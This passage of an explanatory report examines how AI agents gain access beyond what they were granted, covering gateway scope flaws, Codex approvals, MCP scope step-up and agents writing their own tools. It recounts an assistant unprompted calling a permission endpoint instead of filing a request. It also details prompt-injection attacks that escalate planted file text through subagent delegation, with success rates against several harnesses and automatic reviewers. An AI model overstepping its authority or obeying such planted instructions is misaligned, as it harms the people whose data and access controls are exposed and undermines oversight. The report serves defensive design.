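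### Where the check belongs

These flaws suggest that the attenuation check belongs in the function that issues authority. Every route to a new token would then go through the check, including chat commands and routes that developers add later. The function should require the caller's scopes as an argument and refuse to issue anything if they are missing. Wu Long also recommended making the argument required, because that would have forced the chat command's developer to decide what to pass, and he advised testing each route separately.

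OpenClaw's code made this harder because rotation and approval were separate functions, so developers had to add the scope comparison to each. Going by the version numbers, they fixed rotation eleven days before approval. If both functions had obtained their tokens from a single function that compared the scopes, the first fix could have covered both.

As in Kubernetes, the first administrator needs an exception. OpenClaw's exception applies to a browser that the owner sets up directly on the gateway's computer. It uses a short-lived, single-use code tied to a fixed set of scopes and a particular browser key. This is safer than treating every caller without scopes as trusted, because other parts of the program can't qualify for the exception by leaving out an argument.

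Even a compulsory check depends on correct information about the caller. If the gateway had treated the shared password as proof of full operator access during the silent reconnection, the comparison would have passed. Some of OpenClaw's web interfaces still give a client with the shared password the full default operator scopes, even if the client asks for fewer, so the office can't rely on scopes to restrict a tablet that knows the password.

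OpenClaw now offers optional roles that set the maximum access each identified person can have. Like an AWS permissions boundary, a role can remove access but never add it. If the receptionist's role excludes operator.admin, the gateway refuses a request for that scope without sending it for approval. A company has to configure these roles itself, and OpenClaw's *Identity and roles* says they are meant for people who already trust each other. For people who don't, OpenClaw recommends separate gateways.

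None of this separates duties. Under OpenClaw's current rules, a paired device without operator.admin can approve only requests that concern itself. Previously, a device with limited pairing access could act on other devices' requests, which GitLab's *GHSA-xrq9-jm7v-g9h7* (2026) reported as a low-severity flaw. The front-desk tablet can therefore no longer approve colleagues' phones, so the owner must.

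Self-approval is harmless while attenuation works. If another route omits the check, the tablet could request administrator access and approve its own request. A gateway that always required a second person to approve new scopes would still have some protection, but a single-user assistant may not have a second person to ask.

### Evidence of exploitation

The five advisories describe faults in ordinary code that a caller with some existing access could exploit. They don't report a language model escalating its own privileges. An LLM agent could have made the same calls, but only with a pairing token and a reason to make them, such as a hidden instruction.

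There is little evidence that people exploited the flaws either. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation of the rotation flaw on 30 March 2026 (MITRE's *CVE-2026-32922*, 2026) or of the silent reconnection on 14 April (GCVE). The security vendor Action1's page *CVE-2026-33579* also reports no verified attacks using the rotation flaw or the chat command. These assessments are either undated or from around the time of disclosure, so they can't rule out later attacks.

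The creator of OpenClaw considered the practical risk from the chat-command flaw very low, especially for people who used it as a personal assistant. An attacker needed access to the gateway and permission to send commands, and OpenClaw's default Telegram settings blocked unknown senders. Others in the Hacker News discussion disagreed. They cited a claim that more than 135,000 gateways were open to the internet and that 63% of these had no authentication, which would let a stranger get pairing access without a password. Several commenters couldn't find a reliable source for those figures, and the Reddit post that had popularised them was no longer available.

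Goodin still advised users to assume that an attacker had got in and to check their logs for device approvals from the previous week. The advice was sensible even without reports of attacks, because an attacker's approval could look like a normal one. Users should also review their list of paired devices, since installing an update doesn't necessarily remove a device an attacker has already added.

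## Codex and the Model Context Protocol: agents that ask for more access

Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for companies, was testing an assistant that could file access requests for employees. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant called the permission endpoint, which changes who has access, instead of filing a request as it was supposed to. Nobody had told it to do this. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vuppala says this wasn't an attack and attributes it to an eager assistant trying to solve the tester's problem.

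He doesn't say whether the call worked, and one anecdote can't show how often agents do this. But if the endpoint accepted the assistant's credential, the assistant could have granted access from the start, because the credential determined what it could do, whatever its instructions said.

Vuppala proposes separating the power to request access from the power to grant it. In his design, an employee asks the assistant for permission to view a dashboard. Once the employee confirms the details, the assistant may submit one request, limited to that employee's account, that dashboard and that level of access. The assistant can check who has access through its connection to the dashboard application, but it can't change access. Only a separate provisioning service can do that, using a credential the assistant never receives, and only after an approval is recorded in the request system. The service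 takes the details of the grant from that record and ignores any the assistant supplies.

If Emily then says the owner is out and asks the assistant to give her access, the assistant may still try the endpoint, but the application refuses. Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) gives similar advice for an agent that can add recovery email addresses to accounts. The identity check should rely on the signed-in session, because an attacker can control the conversation but not the session.

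Vuppala also points out that an approval is no safeguard if the agent can click the approve button itself. For riskier requests, he recommends a confirmation that the agent can't produce, such as a tap on a passkey.

Coding agents make requests like Emily's all the time, because they often find out what access they need only after they have started work.

### Codex's sandbox and approval policy

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on OpenAI's servers or on the user's computer. On the user's computer, two settings limit what it can do.

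The first is the sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces on the commands Codex runs. In the default mode for local work, Codex can edit files in the current project folder and run routine commands there, but it cannot access the network. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, any program that Codex runs is subject to the same limits.

The second is the approval policy, which determines when Codex must stop and ask. Under the "on-request" policy, Codex works freely inside the sandbox and asks before going beyond it. Under "never", it doesn't ask, so it can't do anything the sandbox blocks. Users can also choose full access, which removes both the sandbox and the prompts. OpenAI's *权限*, a Chinese-language guide to the permission modes, explains that full access and automatic review appear in the desktop app's menu only after the user enables them in the settings.

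Some folders stay read-only even inside the project. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists these as the project's version history and two folders for the agent's own configuration. Without this protection, Codex might be able to loosen its own limits by editing a file, without anyone seeing a request.

The default sandbox restricts writing much more than reading. OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, a guide for developers who build their own apps around Codex, describes sandbox settings that allow full read access unless someone narrows it. Codex may therefore be able to read private files that have nothing to do with its task. This is less dangerous while the network is off, because Codex can't easily send those files anywhere. A request for network access therefore deserves extra attention, because the developer is also deciding whether anything Codex can read may leave the computer.

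Companies can set these limits for their employees. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes named profiles that combine file and network rules. An administrator can list the profiles that employees may select, and Codex then refuses all others, including any that OpenAI adds in later versions. Microsoft's list for agents, by contrast, contains only what Entra refuses.

### One request, from refusal to decision

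Suppose a developer asks Codex to improve the program that draws the company's organisation charts, and Codex needs to download a drawing library.

1. Codex runs a command to download the library. The sandbox blocks the connection.
2. Codex asks to run the command with network access. The harness holds the command and creates an approval request, which can include the command, the folder and a reason. If the request is only for network access, it names the destination.
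3. By default, the harness sends the request to the developer's app, which shows a prompt. The developer can accept, decline or cancel.
4. If the developer has chosen automatic review, a separate Codex agent decides instead. It sees the exact action and a shortened transcript with the user's messages, the first agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and results. It doesn't see the first agent's hidden reasoning.
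5. If the reviewer approves, the command runs. If it refuses, Codex receives the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome another way. It must find a materially safer approach or stop and ask the developer.

The first agent writes the request but doesn't answer it, so Codex meets Vuppala's condition about the approve button. A company that builds its own app for Codex could undo this by having the app accept every request automatically.

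Codex can also ask for broader access than a single command needs. Mousseau (2026), in *app-server-protocol*, describes a tool added in March 2026 that lets the model request additional permissions while it works. The app replies with an approved subset of the requested permissions. If Codex asks to write to two more folders and use the network, the developer can allow just one of the folders.

The reviewing agent judges how risky an action is and whether the user authorised it. Under the default policy, it can approve low-risk and medium-risk actions. It can approve a high-risk action only if there is enough evidence that the user authorised it and no rule forbids it. The policy requires it to refuse all critical-risk actions.

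Codex treats a failed review as a refusal, so an action doesn't run if the reviewer's answer is unreadable or arrives too late. OpenClaw's approval function, by contrast, let requests through when it didn't receive the caller's scopes.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* also describes a limit on repeated requests. Codex stops a turn after three refusals in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. The developer can approve one retry of the exact action that was refused. The reviewer is told about the approval and reviews the action again, but can still refuse it if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

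### How long an approval lasts

The developer can accept a command once, accept it for the rest of the session, or add a lasting rule that allows similar commands in future. For file changes, only the first two options are available. A single network approval can release several waiting requests, because Codex groups them by destination.

A lasting rule can give Codex far more access than it originally requested. OpenAI researchers Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of the company's own users had allowed every command that begins with "python". Python is a general programming language, so such a rule lets Codex write almost any program and run it outside the sandbox without asking. One user had permanently allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with no sandbox and no prompts.

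These users had themselves accepted the rules, much as an administrator accepts the Graph permission that lets a program grant other permissions. The wording of the rule or permission doesn't show how much the program can reach. OpenAI recommends narrow rules, such as one that allows a project's test command, and says that broad ones often remove the boundary the reviewer is supposed to guard.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, offers a similar range of choices. According to codenote's *Giving AI Coding CLIs Full Permission to Run Autonomously*, a comparison on a developer's personal site, Claude Code asks by default before every file change and command. Users on some paid plans can choose an auto mode that relies on an AI safety review. Another setting skips permission prompts altogether, which codenote recommends only for isolated environments. If that description is still accurate,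 Claude Code's default gives users more chances to catch a mistake than Codex's does, but also many more prompts to read.

### When a token lacks the right scope

Codex's sandbox controls commands on one computer, but agents also use tools that run elsewhere. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to such tools. An MCP server provides the tools, and an MCP client in the agent's harness calls them.

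Codex has its own approval step for these calls. It may ask the user for approval when a tool's developer has described the tool as having side effects, and it always asks when the developer has described it as destructive. Codex therefore relies on developers to describe their tools correctly. Approving a call doesn't add anything to the access token, so the server can still refuse the call.

Suppose the chart agent works for Tom in accounts and has a token that lets it read files on the company's document server. It tries to save a chart there. *Authorization* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol's current revision of 28 July 2026, sets out what happens next.

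1. The client sends the call with its token.
2. The server refuses. Its reply gives "insufficient_scope" as the error and names the scope that the operation needs, which here is permission to write files.
3. The client combines that scope with those it has requested before. It asks the authorisation server, the system that issues tokens, for a new token that covers them all.
4. The authorisation server shows Tom a consent page in his browser, and he accepts.
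5. The client receives the new token and repeats the call.

The server lists the scopes an operation needs, and the client must treat that list as authoritative for that operation. The authorisation server decides what to issue. The model chooses the call that leads to the request, but not the scopes. If a hidden instruction made the chart agent try to delete files, Tom might see a genuine consent page for the deletion, and he could easily mistake it for part of his own task.

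Tom may also know little about who is responsible for the list of scopes. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) notes that these relationships can extend across several systems and organisations. Under the specification, servers should ask only for the scopes an operation needs, but a badly configured server could ask for more. *feat(server): OAuth scope challenge support (step-up auth)* (SamMorrowDrums, 2026) proposes a change that would let a server's developer declare the required scopes for each tool, and would check the client's token against them before the tool runs. A company could then review the list before connecting any agents.

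### Scopes that accumulate

Each new request includes the old scopes as well as the new ones. If S is the set of scopes the client has requested so far and C is the set the server now requires, the client asks for S ∪ C. In the chart agent's case:

| What the agent tries to do | Scope the server requires | Scopes the client then requests |
|---|---|---|
| Read last year's chart | Read files | Read files |
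| Save the new chart | Write files | Read files, write files |
| Send colleagues a link | Share files | Read files, write files, share files |
| Read next year's staffing plan | Read files | No new request |

In the last row, the agent only needs to read a file, but its token also lets it write and share files. The union rule exists because a server may name only the missing scope, and a client that requested that scope alone would get a token that no longer covered its earlier work. The rule saves Tom from approving the same scopes repeatedly, but it doesn't remove scopes when the agent finishes a task.

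The rule also refers to scopes the client has *requested*, whether or not it received them. Read literally, it would make the client ask again for a scope Tom had refused, so he might have to refuse it several times.

A client must name the server it wants a token for, and servers must reject tokens issued for other servers. This limits the damage, because the scopes that build up on the document server can't be used on the payroll server.

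The consent page protects Tom only if he is there to see it. The Model Context Protocol specification also lets a client acting on its own behalf request more scopes or give up. If that client runs overnight, the authorisation server has to use its own rules to decide whether to grant the scopes, and the specification doesn't cover how that server works. A company should therefore configure the server with a fixed maximum set of scopes for each unattended agent.

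Even if a user consented to a scope, they may have left by the time the agent uses it. WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, gives the example of an agent that calls a tool to delete a production database. The request goes ahead because the user granted the necessary scope three hours earlier, and the server has no standard way to check whether the user is still there. An approval prompt like Codex's can provide that check because it appears when the agent is about to act.

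Not every client supports the procedure properly. In February 2026 a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reported in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026) that Cursor showed the error but offered no way to consent, so the user had to log out completely and start again. This is one report about one version, and Cursor may have fixed the problem since. Still, when a client makes it this hard to grant access later, it encourages people to accept every scope at the start.

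### Approval fatigue

Codex's default prompts and MCP's consent pages both depend on someone reading them. Approval fatigue is the tendency to accept requests with little thought after seeing too many. Trębacz and her colleagues at OpenAI say that some Codex users approve commands they don't fully understand, because they lack the expertise, are tired of reviewing, or both. The researchers don't say how often this happens.

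In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone with an approval prompt, often for a mundane network call or a simple script.

The lasting rules for Python commands and the researchers' observation that frustrated users switch to full access are both indirect evidence of fatigue. But users who switch to full access are turning prompts off rather than accepting them without reading.

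A high approval rate wouldn't prove that people were careless either, because a careful reader would also approve nearly all of those 720 requests if nearly all were harmless. To measure scrutiny, researchers would have to mix harmful requests with ordinary ones and count how many of the harmful ones people refused. OpenAI tested its reviewing model on harmful requests but doesn't report testing people the same way, so its results don't establish whether the model is a better reviewer than a tired developer.

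Another way to reduce the number of prompts is to predict how the user would answer them. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied what influences people's permission decisions and used the results to train an assistant that predicts them. Its predictions were 85.1% accurate, but only 66.9% accurate when it knew nothing about a person's earlier decisions. Even a history of one to four queries improved accuracy noticeably. A stricter confidence threshold raised accuracy to 94.4% but left many requests undecided.

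Wu and colleagues argue that people need permission controls to keep meaningful control over their agents, but that conventional permission controls don't suit agents that act automatically. Their assistant might spare users many prompts, but it would be a poor second party because it learns from the user's own decisions. If Tom usually accepts requests without reading them, the assistant will learn to accept them too.

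### Does a second model separate duties?

OpenAI's reviewing agent applies a written policy, which makes it a better candidate for a second party. Trębacz and colleagues argue that training the main agent to complete the user's task pushes it to treat an approval step as an obstacle, and Vuppala's assistant behaved in much that way. The reviewer only decides whether one proposed action should run, and it gains nothing from the task being finished.

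The reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests in OpenAI's sample and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the user saw three requests instead of 720.

The researchers also tested the reviewer on harmful actions. The reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 with a low reasoning setting. Some of the test cases were synthetic because OpenAI's real traffic contains too few dangerous actions.

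| Test | What the reviewer had to catch | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Overeagerness | Unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations | 90.3% |
| Prompt injection | Hidden instructions to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data | 99.3% |
| Prompt injection, all categories | The same, plus destructive deletions and data tampering | 90.2% |
| MonitoringBench, hard version | At least one action in a harmful sequence | 96.1% |

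The reviewer missed almost one in ten cases of overeagerness, the closest match to Vuppala's assistant. The researchers say that in most of the misses in the broader injection test, the reviewer rated the case as not serious enough to block, and that they often agreed. They also found that more powerful models did better, so a newer reviewer may do better than these April 2026 figures suggest.

The main doubt is whether the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the main agent. Suppose the main agent misunderstands its instructions in 20 tasks and each time asks to do something harmful. A reviewer that missed 10% of harmful requests, independently of the main agent's errors, would approve two of them. But a reviewer that tended to misunderstand the same instructions might approve most of the 20. Both agents run on OpenAI's models, so some overlap is likely. The test results don't show how much,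 because OpenAI doesn't report harmful requests that the main agent made by mistake as a separate figure.

The agents also share much of their information. The reviewer reads a transcript that includes tool results, so a misleading document that reaches the main agent may also reach the reviewer. The 99.3% result suggests the reviewer usually resists hidden instructions of the most serious kinds. However, OpenAI's own testers were able to mislead it into approving commands in some cases, and the company says automatic review does not guarantee security.

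Codex's reviewer can make its own read-only checks, but OpenAI says it rarely does. It usually bases its decision on the transcript of the other agent's work. In Clark and Wilson's bookkeeping example, by contrast, the person who records a delivery doesn't rely on the buyer's word that the goods arrived.

By default, the developer who sets the task also decides whether a person or a model reviews requests. The developer can write the reviewer's policy, or remove the reviewer by switching to full access. A developer in a hurry has the same incentive to finish the task as the main agent, so the review is not an independent check.

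A company's administrators can restrict which reviewers employees may use, and a company policy overrides the developer's own. Neither the developer nor the agent can then choose who decides or on what basis. The administrator becomes the second party, but decides in advance and in general terms, and relies on a model to apply that decision to each request.

This arrangement is reasonable for a coding agent's everyday requests, especially if the developer would otherwise turn the prompts off. It is much less suitable for roles, credentials and permission grants, where one wrong approval can let an agent get everything else. Vuppala's design is safer for those because the provisioning service acts only on a recorded approval and never reads the conversation, so neither a persuasive user nor a hidden instruction can influence it.

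## Agents that write their own tools

Vuppala's assistant can't grant access because a separate service holds the credential. An agent that writes code may be able to extend its access another way, by building a tool that later runs with permissions the agent doesn't have.

### From Minecraft to coding agents

*Voyager* (2023) describes an agent that used GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft. The agent saved its programs in a library of skills, built harder skills from simpler ones, and could reuse the library in a new Minecraft world. In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (2023), a powerful model wrote Python functions and a cheaper model used them to answer similar requests. This division of work was meant to save money, not to have one model check the other.

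Coding agents now write tools as part of ordinary work. Live-SWE-agent, which fixes reported software bugs, starts with little more than a command line. Its instructions, reproduced in *Learning from Repair Experience* (2026), tell it to create at least a simple editing tool and suggest that it write others for the task. It mainly uses these tools in later steps of the same task, according to *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026). *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes another agent, Alita, which writes MCP services when it needs them.

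Agents can also write files that change how they behave later. A skill is a short instruction file for one kind of work. The harness usually loads the skill's name and description at the start of a session and the rest when the agent uses it. Hermes, an open-source agent, has a background review that writes new skills from its recent work. The main agent can also delegate a task to a subagent, a helper with its own instructions and a fresh context.

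### One report tool, four results

Suppose Tom in accounts has an agent that adds up each department's spending every month. The agent writes a script to do this, and the script becomes the report tool. Ruth, the finance administrator, has an agent that runs with her permissions. The company is considering giving the tool a service principal so it can run on a schedule.

| Permission | Tom's agent | Tool's own service principal | Ruth's agent |
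|---|---|---|---|
| Read department spending | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write to the shared reports folder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read salary records | No | Yes | Yes |
| Approve payments | No | No | Yes |

If Tom's agent runs the tool under its own identity, the tool can do only what the agent could already do step by step. However, the tool persists, so a mistake or hidden instruction that got into the code in March still takes effect in June. Individual actions also go unreviewed, because an approver who would have seen five actions now sees one command that starts a script.

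*When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen et al., 2026) reports that Codex's automatic reviewer can open a script the agent wrote before deciding whether to let it run, but Claude Code's can't. If the user has permanently approved the command that runs the script, later versions of the script may run without any review.

The company then gives the tool its own service principal so that the report can include staff costs. Tom's agent still has no permission to read salaries. If it can only run the tool, and the tool returns one total per department, it gets those totals. In a department with one employee, the total is that person's salary. If the agent can edit the tool's code, it can do anything the service principal can do, including read every salary record. Using iam:PassRole to attach a role to an AWS function has the same effect.

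A tool can also gain access when someone else runs it. Suppose the script reads every file it can open in the finance folder and saves the details behind its totals in the shared reports folder. This shortcut is harmless when Tom's agent runs the script, but when Ruth's agent runs it, the script copies salary records into a folder that Tom can read. The leak happens without an attack or any change to the code or permission records. A malicious version could include a payment approval that fails whenever Tom's agent runs it and succeeds the first time Ruth's does.

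Attenuation doesn't prevent this, because nobody grants a permission. The case resembles Hardy's confused deputy with the roles reversed. In Hardy's example, a user gave a misleading file name to a compiler that had the authority. Here the user has the authority, and the program determines how it is used.

The last result can happen without anyone running the code. Suppose Tom's agent reads a supplier's invoice that contains a hidden instruction and copies that instruction into the description of a skill for using the report tool. Ruth's agent would probably have ignored the instruction in an invoice, but in a skill description it may appear among the instructions that her agent's model has learned to follow.

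### How text gains standing

A harness labels each piece of text it gives to a model with a level. Developers' instructions usually go at the system level, requests at the user level, and the contents of files and web pages at the tool level. Model providers train their models to give the higher levels more weight, which is one of the main defences against hidden instructions.

He et al. studied "instruction privilege escalation", which occurs when the harness builds a new context and gives a piece of text a higher privilege level than it had when it first reached the agent. For example, an agent reads a task in a project file, which is tool-level text, and delegates it to a subagent. The harness passes the task to the subagent as a user message, so the subagent treats it as a request from the user, who never saw it.

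The researchers tested six coding harnesses. In each test, a user asked the agent to set up a harmless to-do application, while an attacker controlled only files in the project. The 13 attack objectives included stealing credentials, deleting a database and opening remote access to the computer. The harmful code was in plain text, so the models had a fair chance of recognising it.

For comparison, the researchers first tried three known methods of hiding instructions in files, with up to ten attempts each, but most failed. With delegation, they achieved all 13 objectives on all six harnesses, and again on the three that offered automatic review.

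| Harness and model | Objectives achieved by the best known method | Delegation attempts that succeeded | The same, with automatic review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 0 of 13 | 31.7% | 37.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0 of 13 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7 of 13 | 61.7% | Not offered |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3.7 Max | 1 of 13 | 61.7% | 59.1% |
| Kimi, Kimi 3 | 0 of 13 | 64.9% | Not offered |
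| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 13 | 72.5% | Not offered |

In one Codex test, the reviewer rated an action as high risk but allowed it because "the user explicitly approved this exact action". The approval had come from the attacker's file through the main agent. A false record of authorisation can therefore lead the reviewer to allow a dangerous action even when it rates the risk correctly, so its high catch rates in OpenAI's own tests are weak evidence that it would stop this kind of attack.

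He and colleagues also moved text to the system level by getting the agent to install a custom subagent. Installation succeeded in 46.2% of trials on Claude Code and in all trials on Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode. When the subagent's instructions openly described the harm, the attack succeeded in 55 of 117 combinations of objective and configuration, none of them on Claude Code. When the instructions only pointed to a separate script, it succeeded in all of them. Stored goals and scheduled tasks worked too, because the harness later presents their text as a user message.

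"All 13 objectives" means at least one success per objective within ten attempts, and a real attacker may not get ten. The researchers also adapted their wording to each harness and were less direct with Claude Code. The rates therefore apply to a prepared attacker, and each harness was tested with one model. They are still strong evidence that the label matters, because the same harmful code usually failed when the instruction to run it stayed at the tool level.

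*What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in a wider study of 12 harnesses. It confirmed 282 sources of text that the harnesses load into context, such as memory files, skill descriptions and settings, and 183 of these entered at the system level. It also listed 1,761 possible paths for text to reach a higher level, persist for longer, or both. With GPT-5.5, planted text reached its target on 1,315 paths, and the agent followed it on 1,034 of those. The planted text contained only harmless test instructions, so these figures count routes for an attack, not completed attacks.

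Li and colleagues found that most harnesses place a skill's description at the system level, but Claude Code and Qwen Code place it at the user level.

He et al. propose no defence. They trace the problem to harnesses losing the record of where text came from, so one possible fix is to keep that record and show it to both the model and the reviewer. Li et al. want vendors to publish a manifest listing every source a harness loads, with each source's level and scope. A manifest would help a company decide which files an agent must not write, but it wouldn't stop the agent from writing them. Li et al. are also discussing with vendors whether to load fewer sources and filter out malicious instructions. Newer versions of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline mitigate the attacks they reported.

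### How often agents write unsafe tools

An agent can also write an unsafe tool by accident, with no attacker involved. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) tested agents on 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, for example to unpack an archive. The second was similar but more sensitive, such as unpacking an archive that contained a file path designed to write outside the intended folder. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether the agent handled the second task safely.

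Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, at 56%, and GPT-4o had the highest, at 76%. The others were Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models. All of these models are now old. The test also had only 25 cases, so a single case changes a model's score by four percentage points.

On average, the tool itself was faulty in 34.5% of cases. In another 31%, the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, for instance by leaving out a check. Inspecting a tool when the agent writes it would therefore miss almost half of these failures.

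Shao and colleagues also describe an agent that wrote a tool to remove a fixed list of personal details, such as names and phone numbers, from customer data. The agent later used the tool on medical data, where it left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients. The report tool fails for Ruth in much the same way, because its design didn't suit its second use. In the experiment, however, the agent reused its own tools and didn't pass them to somebody with wider rights.

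Agents were even less careful with other people's code. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular projects and asked six models to turn them into tools. The models refused between 0.27% and 7.28% of the time. When told to assess the project's safety first, one Qwen model refused 69.0% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 68.5%, so both still accepted almost a third of the malicious samples.

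Even tools meant to protect an agent can be faulty. In *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026), agents wrote their own safety checks, and on average, more than 20% of the first versions from GPT-4o and DeepSeek contained vulnerabilities. The agents reused more than half of their tools, so one fault could affect many tasks.

In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed agents' skills from one session to the next. They tested Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw, all running on MiniMax-M2.7, with several methods of learning skills from experience. Each test began with nine malicious tasks and nine related harmless ones. The researchers then cleared everything except the skills and gave the agent three harmless tasks in a new session.

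Agents wrote unsafe skills in all 21 combinations of agent and method, loaded one in a new session in 19, and did harm there in 15. Replacing the malicious tasks with harmless ones cut the average rate of harm in the new session from 13.1% to 1.5%. Agents in ordinary use would probably see far fewer malicious tasks than these did. But in two combinations examined more closely, most of the increase in harm had already appeared after the first three malicious tasks.

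### Whether a right can leak

A company would like to know in advance whether any sequence of grants and new tools could give Tom's agent access to salaries. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proved that no algorithm can answer this kind of question for every system.

Their model is a table with a row for each principal and a column for each thing a principal might use, including other principals. Each cell lists one principal's rights over one thing. Commands change the table by adding or deleting rights and by creating or destroying rows and columns, and a command can first check that certain rights are present. A right leaks if some sequence of commands can put it in a cell that didn't have it.

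The proof shows that such a table can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each principal represents one square of the machine's tape, and its rights record the symbol written there. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another principal. The chosen right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can predict for every machine whether this will happen. Harrison and colleagues add that whether a right can leak may be undecidable even for a single fixed set of commands.

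If commands can't create anything, the table has a fixed size, so a program can in principle check every possible version of it. Three principals, four things and two rights give 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 possible entries, which makes 2²⁴ (about 17 million) possible tables. With 20 principals, 50 things and five rights, there are 5,000 possible entries and 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible tables. Harrison and colleagues showed that the question is decidable in this case but PSPACE-complete, so the time needed probably grows exponentially in the worst cases.

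A cautious answer is often enough for a company, and it takes much less computation. Commands in this model can check that a right is present but never that it is absent, so leaving extra rights in the table can't block a command. A program can therefore ignore deletions and keep applying every command until nothing new appears. In the larger example, it can add at most 5,000 entries before it stops. If Tom's agent has no right to read salaries when the program stops, it can never gain one under those rules. If it does have the right, the path may be real or a false alarm, and a person has to check it.

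So a bounded agent framework may still be verifiable despite the theorem. Harrison and colleagues said that it only forces designers to consider restricted or individual cases. They gave an algorithm for systems in which each command performs one operation, though they thought such systems unrealistic. Tripunitara and Li later addressed an error in the analysis of how hard that case is, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. The textbook chapter *Chapter 3. Foundational Results* describes a different 1976 system, by Jones, Lipton and Snyder, in which decision time grows linearly with the system's size.

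For a framework designer, the important step is creating principals. A tool with its own service principal adds a row to the table, but Tom's agent can write a thousand scripts that run under the agent's own identity without adding any. A framework could create ten tool identities in advance, each with fixed permissions, and let agents propose code only for those. An AWS permissions boundary is a looser version of this, because it still allows new roles.

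The check is reliable only if the table is complete. If Ruth's agent runs code that Tom's agent can edit, Tom's agent has indirect access to whatever Ruth's can read, and the table must record that. Harrison and colleagues show how to model such indirect rights. A designer who leaves them out could correctly prove that Tom's agent never gains the right to read salaries, even though the report tool copies the salaries into Tom's folder. The table also needs an entry for any file whose text a harness will load at a higher level.

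They also recommend removing trusted principals from the table before asking the question, since anyone who can grant the right would make the answer trivial. For an agent framework, that means removing the approvers and checking whether the agent can still gain the right.

### Between writing and registering

Under Clark and Wilson's rule, whoever creates a procedure may not execute it, so Tom's agent could not run its own script. This is too strict as long as the script runs only under the agent's identity, because a second party would be reviewing code that can do nothing the agent couldn't do directly.

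An agent should be able to propose registering a tool, but a second party should complete the registration. Registering a tool here means making it available to other people or agents, giving it credentials, or putting its text where a harness will load it automatically. Each of these can give the agent's work more authority than the agent has.

For the report tool, the reviewer would approve one version of the code, the identity it runs under, the people who may run it, and the wording of its description. The approved copy must be stored where Tom's agent can't change it, which rules out the shared reports folder. An edited version would need a new approval. A reviewer who knew that Ruth would use the tool could ask why it opens every file it can read, and insist that it open only the spending files.

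The reviewer also has to consider tools together. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* warns that tools that are safe individually can be dangerous in combination. For example, a tool that saves salary totals in a folder and a tool that emails the folder's contents to suppliers might each pass review, but together they would send the salary totals to suppliers.

Shao and colleagues propose scanning each tool for vulnerabilities before it joins the agent's collection, and having a second model review it whenever the agent reuses it in a new context. They didn't test either check, but agents sometimes used sound tools unsafely, which is a good argument for the second check.

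Mao and colleagues tested checks both when the agent wrote a skill and afterward, on OpenClaw with two learning methods. When the agent wrote a skill, one component looked for unsafe steps and another could delete or narrow them but never add text. Later, the system gave priority to skills with a good record and retired those associated with harm. The share of tasks with harm in the new session fell from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the share of tasks the agent completed also fell, from 53.3% to 40.7%.

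A gentler version, which replaced a skill only if the edited one still worked on sample tasks, completed 52.0% of tasks with a 5.3% harm rate. A version that judged skills only by their usefulness completed 72.0%, more than with no checks, but with an 8.0% harm rate. Safety checks therefore don't reduce task completion by a fixed amount, and removing some bad skills may even help an agent. None of these versions was a true separation of duties, because the system still added skills it couldn't repair to the library, with a record of their risk.

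These figures also leave out the time people spend reviewing scripts and waiting for reviews. Suppose Tom's agent writes 40 scripts a month and colleagues want to use three of them. At half an hour per review, checking every script would take 20 hours, while checking only the three to be registered would take an hour and a half. Reviewing only registrations would barely affect agents such as Live-SWE-agent, because most of their tools are never used outside the task they were written for. *Learning from Repair Experience* found that an agent's own tools mainly made it more efficient, and agents would keep that benefit.

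The delay affects shared tools, including repairs to them. If the report tool breaks on the last day of the month, Tom's agent could fix its own copy in minutes, but Ruth would have to wait for a reviewer or do the work by hand. A company could let an automatic check approve small tool changes that require no new permissions, though the check will miss some faults. A person should still review new credentials and any tools that administrators' agents will run, because one bad approval could expose every salary in the company.

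## A proposed mandatory access control system for agents

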